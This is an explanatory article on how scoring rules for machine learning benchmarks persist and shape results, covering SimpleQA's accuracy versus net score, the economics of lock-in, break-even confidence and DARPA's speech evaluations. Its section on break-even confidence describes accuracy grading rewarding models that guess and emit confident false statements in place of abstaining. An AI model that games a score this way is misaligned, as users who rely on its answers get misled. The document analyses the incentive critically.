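# How scoring conventions became locked in across machine learning evaluation

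## Scoring conventions and what it means for one to be locked in

Machine learning researchers compare systems by running them on the same test and reporting a score for each. A scoring convention is the set of shared rules for calculating that score from a system's outputs. The rules cover what counts as correct, how much to penalize a wrong answer or a non-answer, how to average the results, and which software to use. Much of the practice dates from the 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began to run speech and language research as open contests on common data. Often a few people wrote the rules for one programme, and others then kept them for decades. The choice of rule matters because two sensible rules can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

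SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, gives a clear example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built it at OpenAI to find out whether language models can tell what they know from what they don't. A model may answer a question or decline to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on it:

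| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Net score is the share right minus the share wrong, with non-answers counted as zero. o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with about 200 more correct answers, but has a much lower net score because it also gave about 2,400 more wrong ones. A penalty of more than about a twelfth of a point per wrong answer is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

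Net score is not necessarily the right rule. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have a net score of zero and beat both models. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on who will rely on it.

The ranking of the strongest current models also depends on the scoring rule. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test whose present version dates from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score with 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy with 68 percent. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index that penalizes errors, and xAI's Grok 4 came first on accuracy.

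### Some terms

- A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric, which a community of researchers has picked up as a shared way to compare methods. That is the definition of Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. SimpleQA is a benchmark.
- A metric is the formula at the centre of the scoring. It counts success and failure on single outputs and boils the counts down to one number. Accuracy is a metric.
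- A shared task is an evaluation in which several groups run their systems on the same data under the same rules. In the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), for instance, research groups try their search systems on common collections of documents.
- A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score. MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, still has one, although Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put current methods at about 99.87 percent accuracy on it.
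- A headline score is the single number by which a developer announces a system or a table ranks it. For SimpleQA it is often accuracy, which, as Kalai and colleagues point out, is not what the designers of the test intended.

Precision is the share of the items a system returns that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct items that it returns. Suppose a collection holds 20 documents relevant to a query, and a search engine returns 10 documents, 6 of them relevant. Its precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/20. Returning more documents tends to raise recall and lower precision, so evaluators often combine the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is 40 percent here.

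For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues use "correct given attempted", which resembles precision, and "overall correct", which is accuracy and resembles recall. GPT-5-mini has 43.5 percent on the first and 16.0 percent on the second, for an F-score of 23.4, while o4-mini has 21.1 and 20.6 percent, for an F-score of 20.9. GPT-5-mini is ahead on both F-score and net score, but its lead is less than three points on F-score and 51 on net score.

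### The parts of a scoring convention

The metric is only one part of a scoring convention. SimpleQA is a useful example because its designers documented most of their choices.

The first part of a scoring convention is the unit, the thing that earns or loses credit. In SimpleQA the unit is a whole question. Wei and colleagues allowed only short questions with a single answer, because a long response can contain dozens of claims that somebody would have to judge separately. They had question writers ask "which city" instead of "where". In speech recognition the unit is usually a word. In SWE-bench, a programming test, it is a whole reported problem in a piece of software, so a patch that nearly works earns no credit.

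A scoring convention also includes the reference, the human-made answer against which the scorer checks the output. For SimpleQA, one annotator wrote a question and its answer, a second answered it independently, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and attributed half to errors by the grader or the annotator. They attributed the other half, 2.8 percent of the sample, to faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions and reputable sources that contradict each other. A flawless system might therefore score only about 97 percent.

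The scoring of errors and abstentions separated the two models above. SimpleQA's grader sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the boundaries between these grades are also conventions. For example, a response that names the right footballer, then adds a wrong one and expresses uncertainty, counts as incorrect. Accuracy then treats incorrect and not attempted responses the same. To keep them distinct, Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a non-answer and −p for a wrong answer, where the scorer picks p. They admit that any value is somewhat arbitrary. With p = 1 this is net score. With p = 9 a model has to be right on more than 90 percent of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the eight models they tested did.

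Their results also contain a more surprising reversal than the one in the table. GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Haiku only 5.1 percent. Yet Haiku, which declined to answer three quarters of the questions, had the higher net score, at −14.5 compared with −22.6 for GPT-4o. Few people would consider Haiku the better source of facts on that evidence, though some might well prefer it as the less dangerous one.

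Averaging looks harmless. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the usual form as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

where f is the system, D_e the evaluation data, x_i an input, y_i its reference and ℓ the charge for any mismatch between the system's output and the reference. The fraction in front gives every item equal weight. SimpleQA has 858 questions on science and technology and 550 on art, so science counts for more, and a scorer who averaged within each topic first could get a different total from the same answers. Pooling several tests makes these choices larger. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis folds nine evaluations into one figure, and somebody has to decide what each is worth.

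The last part is software. SimpleQA's grader is a language model with a set of instructions. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its decisions and disagreed with two, but another evaluator may use a different grader. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that popular evaluation programs word their prompts differently even for a simple multiple-choice test, though the wording matters little there. The scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions when it works as an agent, matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's result by up to 11 percent and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15 percent.

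Software could also affect scores a good deal on older tests. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a score of 0.488, compared with a published 0.637 from the original code, according to Analytics India Magazine. The order of the models also changed. Two laboratories can therefore name the same benchmark and metric but follow different scoring conventions.

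### Three conditions for lock-in

Plenty of old rules survive, and often there is nothing to explain. A scoring convention is locked in when three conditions hold together:

1. Researchers still use it.
2. Its users know of an alternative that they judge better.
3. The main obstacle to switching is that others have not switched.

The second condition concerns what the users themselves think, so an outside critic with a better formula doesn't satisfy it. The third is the hardest to establish, and it helps to imagine that every other laboratory moved to a new rule tomorrow. If the remaining laboratory would follow, the others were keeping it on the old rule. If it would stay, it either prefers the old rule or is unwilling to rewrite its code and rerun its old systems. The economists Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, treat both a user's own switching costs and network effects,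 the advantages of using what others use, as sources of lock-in, but the third condition covers only network effects.

Economists disagree about what should count as lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reserve their strongest category for cases in which people could feasibly have had something better but did not get it. Their hypothetical example is a world stuck with an inferior video format because "each consumer prefers VHS, given that all other users have VHS". They think such cases are very hard to prove. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains how the term is used by Paul David and Brian Arthur, who developed the theory of path dependence (roughly, that early accidents can fix later outcomes). For them, lock-in means a stable outcome that nobody can remedy if it is inefficient. The three conditions are less demanding than either definition. They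 can be met whether or not switching would be worthwhile, and require only evidence of what users believed and what stopped them from switching.

Following a convention because others do is not a fault in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes David Hume's account, in which people keep to any convention because they expect others to. American drivers stay on the right for that reason, and hardly any of them think the left would be better. Their convention meets the first and third conditions but not the second, so it isn't locked in.

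A convention that persists on merit also fails the second condition, because its users have looked at the alternatives and prefer what they have. Comparability is an awkward case because it is a real benefit, but one that any rule would provide if everybody used it. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, a 2025 study of how benchmark use concentrates, lists easier comparison among the benefits of a small set of common benchmarks. Reporting accuracy only so that readers can compare the result with earlier papers is an example of the third condition, and doesn't yet give a reason to think accuracy is a good metric.

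Habit is also distinct from lock-in. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that researchers adopt accepted benchmarks "often without questioning their assumptions". Such researchers haven't compared the rule with alternatives, and might switch if they learned of a better one. But habit can become lock-in, as it did with railway track width. Puffert recounts that the engineer George Stephenson took the width of his track from coal tramways near Newcastle, where he had used it before. Later engineers mostly favoured broader track, but new lines nearly always matched the lines they had to join, and operators were reluctant to convert existing lines unless their neighbours did.

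Continued use of an old dataset is also separate from lock-in of a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the field's problems, describes an expectation that researchers report results on dominant benchmarks even where more specialised ones might fit better. That may be lock-in of the benchmark, but the scoring rule can have a different history. Humanity's Last Exam introduced 2,500 new questions because leading models had nearly perfect scores on many older tests, but it kept accuracy as the main metric. Conversely, the SimpleQA table above applies two scoring rules to the same questions. A count of papers that still use MNIST would therefore be very weak evidence about whether researchers are locked into using accuracy.

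Five kinds of evidence bear on the three conditions. Theory can explain how a rule might survive even though its users dislike it, but it can't establish that a particular rule did. Plans, guidelines and recollections from the original programmes are the best guide to what people knew and objected to at the time, but they overrepresent the organisers, who wrote most of them. Studies that test metrics against human judgement and count how often papers use them can establish that a better metric existed and that the old one stayed in use, but not why authors kept using it. Cases in which organisers changed a rule come closest to an experiment on the third condition, though other things usually changed at the same time. The scores that developers publish for frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, are direct evidence of current practice, but it is hard to tell from them whether anyone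 wanted to do otherwise.

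## Theory: why a scoring rule can persist and how it changes behaviour

The theory of lock-in comes from economics, and its standard example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers still have a layout that Christopher Sholes arrived at around 1870, largely to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. By 1880, after Remington had begun selling Sholes's machine, the United States had perhaps 5,000 typewriters with the layout, and inventors had already built machines that had no arms to jam. Some of these had a more sensible keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without arms began to offer QWERTY as well.

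David's explanation has four premises:

1. The parts of the system have to fit together. A typewriter is of little use to an office that can't hire anyone who knows its layout, and a typist's skill is of little use without matching machines. David calls this technical interrelatedness.
2. Each new user makes the layout more attractive to the next. An office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and a larger supply of QWERTY typists gave other offices a reason to buy the machine.
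3. Some investments are hard to undo. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily rearrange their habits, so the machines adapted to the typists.
4. Chance affects who gets ahead early. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its first teachers happened to adapt it to Remington's keyboard.

If all four hold, a small early lead can grow until one layout has the whole market, even if it isn't the best one. David thought the typewriter industry had standardized on "the wrong system". He also pointed out that expectations alone can decide the outcome, since people may buy a system merely because they think it will win.

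Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled this idea, and Puffert gives a numerical version. People who prefer technique A and people who prefer technique B arrive in random order, and each chooses one of the two. Each person gets a payoff of 10 from their favourite or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already chosen the technique they pick. At first everyone picks their favourite. But once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, so B never gains another user. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could not have predicted which technique would win.

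Nobody in that version makes a mistake, because neither technique is better for everyone. Arthur's second version is more troubling because people can settle on the technique that is worse in the long run. Technique A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten earlier users. Technique B's starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. The first person therefore picks A, and each choice of A makes it more attractive to the next person. After 90 people have chosen A, its payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 had they chosen B. Arthur (1983) noted in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small inducements can't reverse such an outcome.

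### The reply of Liebowitz and Margolis

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked both the keyboard story and the model. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. A popular version of their case, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), examines the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75 percent faster, while 18 given extra QWERTY training became 28 percent faster. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, whereas for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. The averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. One keyboard expert reported that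 Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, had run the experiment himself.

This is itself a scoring problem, because a famous result depended on computing gains by different rules for two groups.

The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert also cites the ergonomist Donald Norman's estimate of about 10 percent, and concludes that QWERTY is somewhat less efficient, but not by enough to justify retraining anyone. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about who taught touch typing. David's account of how QWERTY won is therefore still plausible, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it was a disastrous choice.

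In their 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general point. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Their example is a person who once parted their hair on the left and has done so ever since. A field that happened to settle on one of two equally good ways of averaging scores would be another.
- In the second degree, people choose sensibly on what they know and later regret it. Evaluation organisers might pick a rule that suits the systems of the day, only for later systems to expose a flaw that costs too much to fix.
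- In the third degree, a better outcome was feasible and known to be worth its cost, at the time or later, and people still didn't get it.

In all three degrees, an observer sees an old standard that everyone uses, so a standard's survival doesn't prove that it beat a better one. Liebowitz and Margolis considered the third degree very rare and used Arthur's second version to explain why. If people know the payoffs and expect more than 30 users, they can all choose B from the start. If they don't know, somebody who does could buy the rights to B, pay the first users to adopt it, and recover the money from later ones. For the bad outcome to persist, someone must know that B is better and yet fail to profit from it.

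Puffert argues that foresight is usually poor, and that remedies can fail even when foresight is good. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. One economic historian has estimated that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the railways would have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone, many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, and regulation made the railways compensate owners for scrapping them. The wagons were replaced only after the state had nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Puffert still hesitates to call this third-degree path dependence, because nobody has worked out what the necessary reform of property rights would have cost.

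The reply seems to carry over only partly to scoring rules. Nobody owns a formula such as word error rate or can charge later users for it, so buying the rights to a better one is not much of a remedy. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves wrote that "less is known" about path dependence outside markets. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argued that path dependence applies to conventions too, partly because shared experience gives people matching expectations and lets them coordinate without a central authority. But researchers in one field read the same papers and meet at the same conferences, which ought to make it easier for them to switch together than it was for thousands of typists and offices. The organiser of a shared task can also change the rule for every participant at once, much as an owner could.

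### A coordination example

Suppose that a field has an old metric and a new one, and every research group agrees that the new one is better. A metric is worth its quality, which is 1 for the old metric and 2 for the new one, plus 3 times the share of other groups that use it. Let s be the share of other groups that have switched. Then

$$u_{\text{old}} = 1 + 3(1-s), \qquad u_{\text{new}} = 2 + 3s$$

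| Share of others on the new metric | Payoff from the old | Payoff from the new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

When everyone uses the old metric, each group gets 4. A group that switches alone drops to 2, so none does, although every group would get 5 if all switched together. Switching becomes the better choice once more than a third of the others have switched, and from then on each switch makes the next more attractive. The example therefore meets all three conditions for lock-in.

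The numbers are invented, but the structure doesn't depend on them. If the new metric is better by d and agreement with others is worth w, switching alone fails whenever w is larger than d, and the tipping point is

$$s^{*} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{d}{2w}$$

With d = 1 and w = 3, this gives a tipping point of one third. The tipping point never rises above a half, however much groups value agreement. If they value agreement less than the improvement in quality, they switch one by one, so there is no lock-in.

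A group can also report both metrics, which gives it the better measure and still lets it compare itself with every other group. This is worth 2 + 3 = 5, minus a penalty for the extra work. The old metric alone is worth 4, so a group gains by reporting both from the start if the penalty is less than 1, and no group has to wait for another. Once nearly all groups report both, they can drop the old metric. If the penalty is 0.5, for example, a group gains by dropping the old metric when more than five sixths of the others report both.

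Old results complicate this, because the groups that published them may no longer exist. Suppose that half of the comparisons a group cares about are with old papers that nobody will rescore. If all the active groups switch together, each gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which is less than the 4 they had. Yet no group would return to the old rule alone, since it would then get only 2.5. The switch could therefore last and still leave the field worse off for some years, until new results supply more than two thirds of the comparisons. Groups can avoid this loss by reporting scores under both rules.

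### What makes returns increase in evaluation

A metric becomes more useful as more people use it, most obviously because authors can compare their results with more past ones. A score of 71, for example, means little without other scores on the same metric.

Reviewers also help keep benchmarks in use. According to *The Benchmark Lottery*, they often complain that a method was not tested on some well-known dataset or did not beat the best published result on it. The paper looked at work with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of it used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *The Benchmark Lottery* argues that such pressure makes it hard to repair a benchmark that turns out to be broken. This evidence concerns datasets, but a reviewer who asks for results on GLUE presumably expects GLUE's usual score as well.

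Scoring software corresponds to David's interlocking parts. Two groups that compute nominally the same metric with different programs may get different numbers, as happened with MMLU. The safe choice is therefore the program everyone else runs, which has the old rule built in.

Finally, developers tune systems to the metric, and this tuning plays the same role as the typists' training. *The Benchmark Lottery* points out that researchers who start late on a popular benchmark can use tricks others have already found for scoring well on it, some of which work nowhere else. Researchers also copy settings, code and even trained models from earlier winners. A new metric would make some of this work useless, and the top-ranked groups stand to lose the most.

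Scoring rules differ from keyboards in one important way, which is that anyone can rescore a system's outputs under a new rule in minutes if the group that ran it has kept them. For both GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the model's accuracy and net score came from the same answers. In the example's terms, the cost of reporting both metrics should often be far less than 1, so the theory predicts that authors will report both. Where they don't, perhaps nobody wants the second number, or perhaps attention is scarce and a headline has room for only one metric even though a results table has room for two.

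### Path dependence in writing on benchmarks

Writers on machine learning have borrowed the term, usually to discuss which kinds of system get built. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare benchmarks with IQ tests. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children may do worse on the next test, and the first test will seem accurate. Likewise, they argue, benchmarks that favour neural networks draw money, software and researchers to them, and neural networks then score even better. They add that nobody knows whether other approaches, such as Bayesian models, would have done as well with the same investment.

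Some researchers have called for performance measures that account for how much computing and tuning went into a system. Such measures have not become widespread, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li regard not adopting them as a choice that disadvantages less popular approaches.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes events similar to Arthur's small events. Developers often introduce a benchmark alongside a new model, and if the model becomes popular, the benchmark may become standard too, regardless of its merits. The test image known as Lena, which image-processing researchers used for decades, comes from a 1972 issue of *Playboy* that somebody reportedly happened to bring in when a laboratory needed a picture. The review also cites a study of 3,765 benchmarks, of which only a small minority became widely used.

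That last figure fits the theory, but it would also fit if most new benchmarks were no better than the old ones. None of these writers has the evidence that Liebowitz and Margolis would ask for, which is an alternative that users thought better and that was worth the effort of switching. They also say little about scoring rules in particular. Their work makes the feedback loop plausible but doesn't measure its strength.

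### Why stable measures are worth keeping

A long-lived measure lets people follow progress over many years and stops researchers from choosing whichever measure makes their own system look best. *The Benchmark Lottery* is a critical paper, but it credits shared benchmarks with helping to bring about major advances. It also describes how, without them, researchers can fit the test to the model in recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where they have had more freedom to pick their own tasks and evaluation criteria.

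Railway history suggests that having many standards can cost more than having one mediocre standard. Puffert reports that many engineers today would choose a broader track than the common 4 feet 8.5 inches, but don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting. Having several different gauges was more wasteful. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, and Spain's trains still run on a different width from France's, which would cost an estimated $5 billion to convert. By analogy, a field where each laboratory picked its own penalty for wrong answers could easily be worse off than one that used the same flawed penalty everywhere.

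Comparability is a strong argument against changing scoring rules often, but a weaker one against replacing a bad rule once, because new results are comparable under any rule that everybody uses. A change does prevent direct comparison with old results, but that matters less if groups keep their outputs or report both metrics for a while.

### The break-even confidence

The rule that a field keeps also affects how its systems behave, and for wrong answers the effect follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A system that has probability p of being right will on average score

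$$p - L(1-p)$$

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. For each of four penalties, the table gives the break-even confidence and the average score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty L | Break-even confidence | Answering at 20% | Answering at 60% | Answering at 95% |
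|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Under binary grading (L = 0), the average score from answering is p and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Suppose a model is only 5 percent sure of its answer to each of 2,000 SimpleQA questions. Guessing on all of them instead of abstaining would add about 100 correct answers, or 2.3 points of accuracy, but it would also produce about 1,900 false statements, which accuracy doesn't penalize. With L = 1, the same guesses would lower the model's score by more than 41 points.

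If developers train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy, they will tend to keep one that guesses, even if the model does no reasoning about how it is scored. o4-mini left only 2.6 percent of SimpleQA unanswered, which is close to the best policy under accuracy, answering every question. This doesn't prove that accuracy scoring caused the behaviour, because an overconfident model could also answer too often.

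Overconfidence is a separate problem, which a penalty reveals but can't correct. If a model is 80 percent confident in its answers but right only 60 percent of the time, at L = 3 it will answer, because its confidence is above the 75 percent threshold, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. The penalty also has to suit the question format. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so a penalty of one third makes the average score from guessing zero, and any smaller penalty still rewards guessing.

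One test with a penalty also has limited influence when the others have none. Suppose developers judge a model by its average over ten equally weighted tests, nine with binary grading and one that deducts 1 point for an error, and the model can't tell which test it is taking. The average penalty is then 0.1, and the break-even confidence is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. A penalty of 1 on every test would raise it to 50 percent, but the tenth test alone would have to deduct 10 points per error to have the same effect. An open rubric, which states the penalty in the question, in principle solves this problem, because the model can apply a different threshold on each test.

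## The documentary record: speech and language evaluations funded by DARPA

Word error rate and the F-measure are two of the most common metrics in language technology, in large part because of evaluations that DARPA funded between 1987 and 1993. The surviving instructions for several of these tests record who chose the rules and which alternatives people proposed. The demand for a common score goes back to two attacks on the field in the 1960s.

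### ALPAC and Pierce

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade and wanted advice on what to do next. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the spending at about $20 million over ten years and reported "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to edit, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while human translators on contract charged $33.

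The committee also distrusted demonstrations. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that produced sentences such as "They prepare ammonite." ALPAC printed these beside four later systems' translations of a Russian biology text, one of which rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". It remarked that the ten-year-old samples were more readable, but the 1954 text had been simple or specially selected, which made the results "deceptively encouraging". The committee's list of work worth funding to improve translation began with practical methods for evaluating it.

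ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. But people read the report differently. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee did not advocate further spending on machine translation research. Hutchins (1996) writes that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years. The translation company Pangeanic points out that a few projects carried on.

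In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Pierce wrote in the abstract, reproduced in slides published by IEEE (2021), that the field had glamour and funds but "results have been less glamorous". Pierce was also rude about the money: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." But Pierce complained mainly about method, calling the work "an experience, not an experiment". The typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

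DARPA's support for this kind of research later stopped for ten years. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, blame the letter for some of the damage to speech funding, but also note that DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme ran until the mid-1970s. The gap therefore opened about six years after the letter, which can't have been its only cause.

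### Charles Wayne and the common task method

Funding resumed around 1986 under Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, who made evaluation the centre of the new speech programme. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Mark Liberman, whose Linguistic Data Consortium distributes many of the shared datasets, has described the score's purpose as protection against what Pierce called "glamour and deceit".

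The arrangement became known as the common task method. As Cieri and colleagues describe it, several teams use shared data to work in parallel towards the same measurable goal. A neutral party regularly tests their systems against criteria fixed in advance. The teams then meet, explain what they changed and how much it helped, and discuss what to do next, including whether to change the criteria.

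This answered Pierce directly. A team could no longer impress a sponsor with sentences of its own choosing, and a failure would show up as a number everyone could compare. Wayne could also show the people who approved budgets a chart of error falling from year to year. For that purpose, a score had to be inexpensive to produce, repeatable and hard to dispute. Capturing everything a user might want mattered less. AAAI, the artificial intelligence society whose magazine published a history by Liberman and Wayne in 2020, calls the method "powerful, efficient, and easy to administer".

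Many speech researchers disliked DARPA's evaluations at first. Liberman recalls complaints that it was like being back in first grade, with somebody telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. But automatic scoring let researchers test their own ideas, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon running their own every hour. Some groups took part without DARPA funding.

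These recollections come from people who benefited from the programme. DARPA helped to found Liberman's consortium in 1992, and Church was among those who revived data-driven methods around the same time. Their claim that nothing else could have been funded cannot be checked, but papers from the time confirm that planning for evaluation began early. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) traces the procedures to a December 1985 draft from DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Contractors discussed and annotated the draft in the summer of 1986, before the first tests.

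The neutral party was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. David Pallett, who ran the tests there, had set out the approach in a 1985 article, *Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers*, which he used as the model for DARPA's procedures. Pallett thought that no test could yet fully characterize a speech recognizer, but that tests with documented procedures and widely available recordings could provide useful benchmarks and some limited ability to predict performance elsewhere. In his view, outsiders could learn very little from poorly documented tests on private recordings.

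### The tests of March 1987

The first tests involved two contractors, the company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). They used the Resource Management corpus, recordings of people reading sentences about naval operations. BBN had written the sentences and Texas Instruments had recorded them. The original plan was to test each type of system on 1,200 sentences. In January 1987 the contractors, the bureau and DARPA's programme manager cut this to 100, because processing was slow and they judged 100 to be enough.

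BBN's system was trained on the voice of each speaker it would be tested on, so its test used 25 sentences from each of four speakers with plenty of training recordings. CMU's system had to recognize speakers it had not been trained on, and its test used ten sentences from each of ten speakers. The two recorded tests were therefore not directly comparable.

Three "live talkers" also visited both sites and read 30 sentences each into a microphone. Two of them were supposed to wait for the system to recognise each sentence before reading the next, but the systems got through only three to five sentences in half an hour, and the talkers read the rest for later processing. The live tests were the part of the evaluation closest to actual use, but the organisers dropped them in 1988 because they took a lot of effort and DARPA no longer thought them necessary.

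For the March 1987 benchmark, the first in this DARPA series, each contractor could use its own scoring software. Pallett required the percentage of sentences with no errors and the percentage of reference words that the system got right. Reporting the rates of wrong, missing and extra words was "valuable, but not required", so contractors did not have to report word error rate. That requirement came later, with the bureau's own scoring software.

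### How word error rate works

To compute word error rate, a program lines up the system's output with the reference transcript and counts three kinds of error. A substitution is a wrong word in place of a right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

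Suppose that somebody says "Show the ships in San Diego" and the system drops "the" but hears everything else. The rules of 1987 treated San Diego as a single hyphenated word, while BBN's system wrote it as two. The alignment is then:

| Reference | SHOW | THE | SHIPS | IN | SAN-DIEGO | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | SHOW | | SHIPS | IN | SAN | DIEGO |
| Error | | deletion | | | substitution | insertion |

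There are three errors against five reference words, so the word error rate is 60 percent, for an output that nobody would misunderstand. Small changes to the rules alter this a great deal:

| Rule | Errors | Reference words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego is one word | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| San Diego is two words | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| San Diego is two words and "the" is optional | 0 | 6 | 0% |

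Text normalisation, the conversion of transcripts and output to a standard spelling, is thus part of the scoring convention. Pallett lists the rules, which drew on material from CMU, BBN and Texas Instruments. Everything was in capitals with no end-of-sentence punctuation, so a system that could punctuate would have received no credit for it. Hong Kong was one word but Bering Strait was two, because "strait" is a geographic term. The year 1987 was three words, NINETEEN EIGHTY SEVEN, whereas the number 1987 was six. These rules are reasonable, and any written standard would have needed similar ones.

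A system that inserts many extra words can have a word error rate above 100 percent, because insertions count as errors. For the same reason, subtracting the rate from 100 does not give the share of words recognised correctly, although BBN called the result "word accuracy".

The formula counts a gap as one deletion and a wrong guess as one substitution, so when it is clear that somebody spoke a word but not which word it was, guessing cannot worsen a recogniser's score. The break-even confidence for such words is zero, as it is under binary grading.

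### What the scoring software settled

By October 1987 the bureau had written a standard scoring program and sent it out. The bureau was neutral, but much of the program came from the contestants. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, reports that BBN, CMU and Texas Instruments supplied their own programs for comparison, and that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supplied another later. The bureau's programmers combined what seemed the best features of each, and they adapted the alignment code from one written at Lincoln Laboratory, after discussions with BBN.

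The program searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. An exact match has no penalty, a deletion has the same penalty as an insertion, and the two together have a larger penalty than one substitution. Without the last condition, the program could treat every misheard word as a deletion plus an insertion. If a system hears "chips" for "ships" in a five-word sentence, one substitution gives a word error rate of 20 percent, while a deletion and an insertion would give 40 percent.

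The contractors also disagreed over which errors ought to count. The software could handle several answers, so the organisers had to choose among its settings:

| Case | Rule for June 1988 |
|---|---|
| A word that sounds the same as the right one | Correct if the system uses no grammar, wrong if it does |
| A synonym, such as MAX for MAXIMUM | Wrong |
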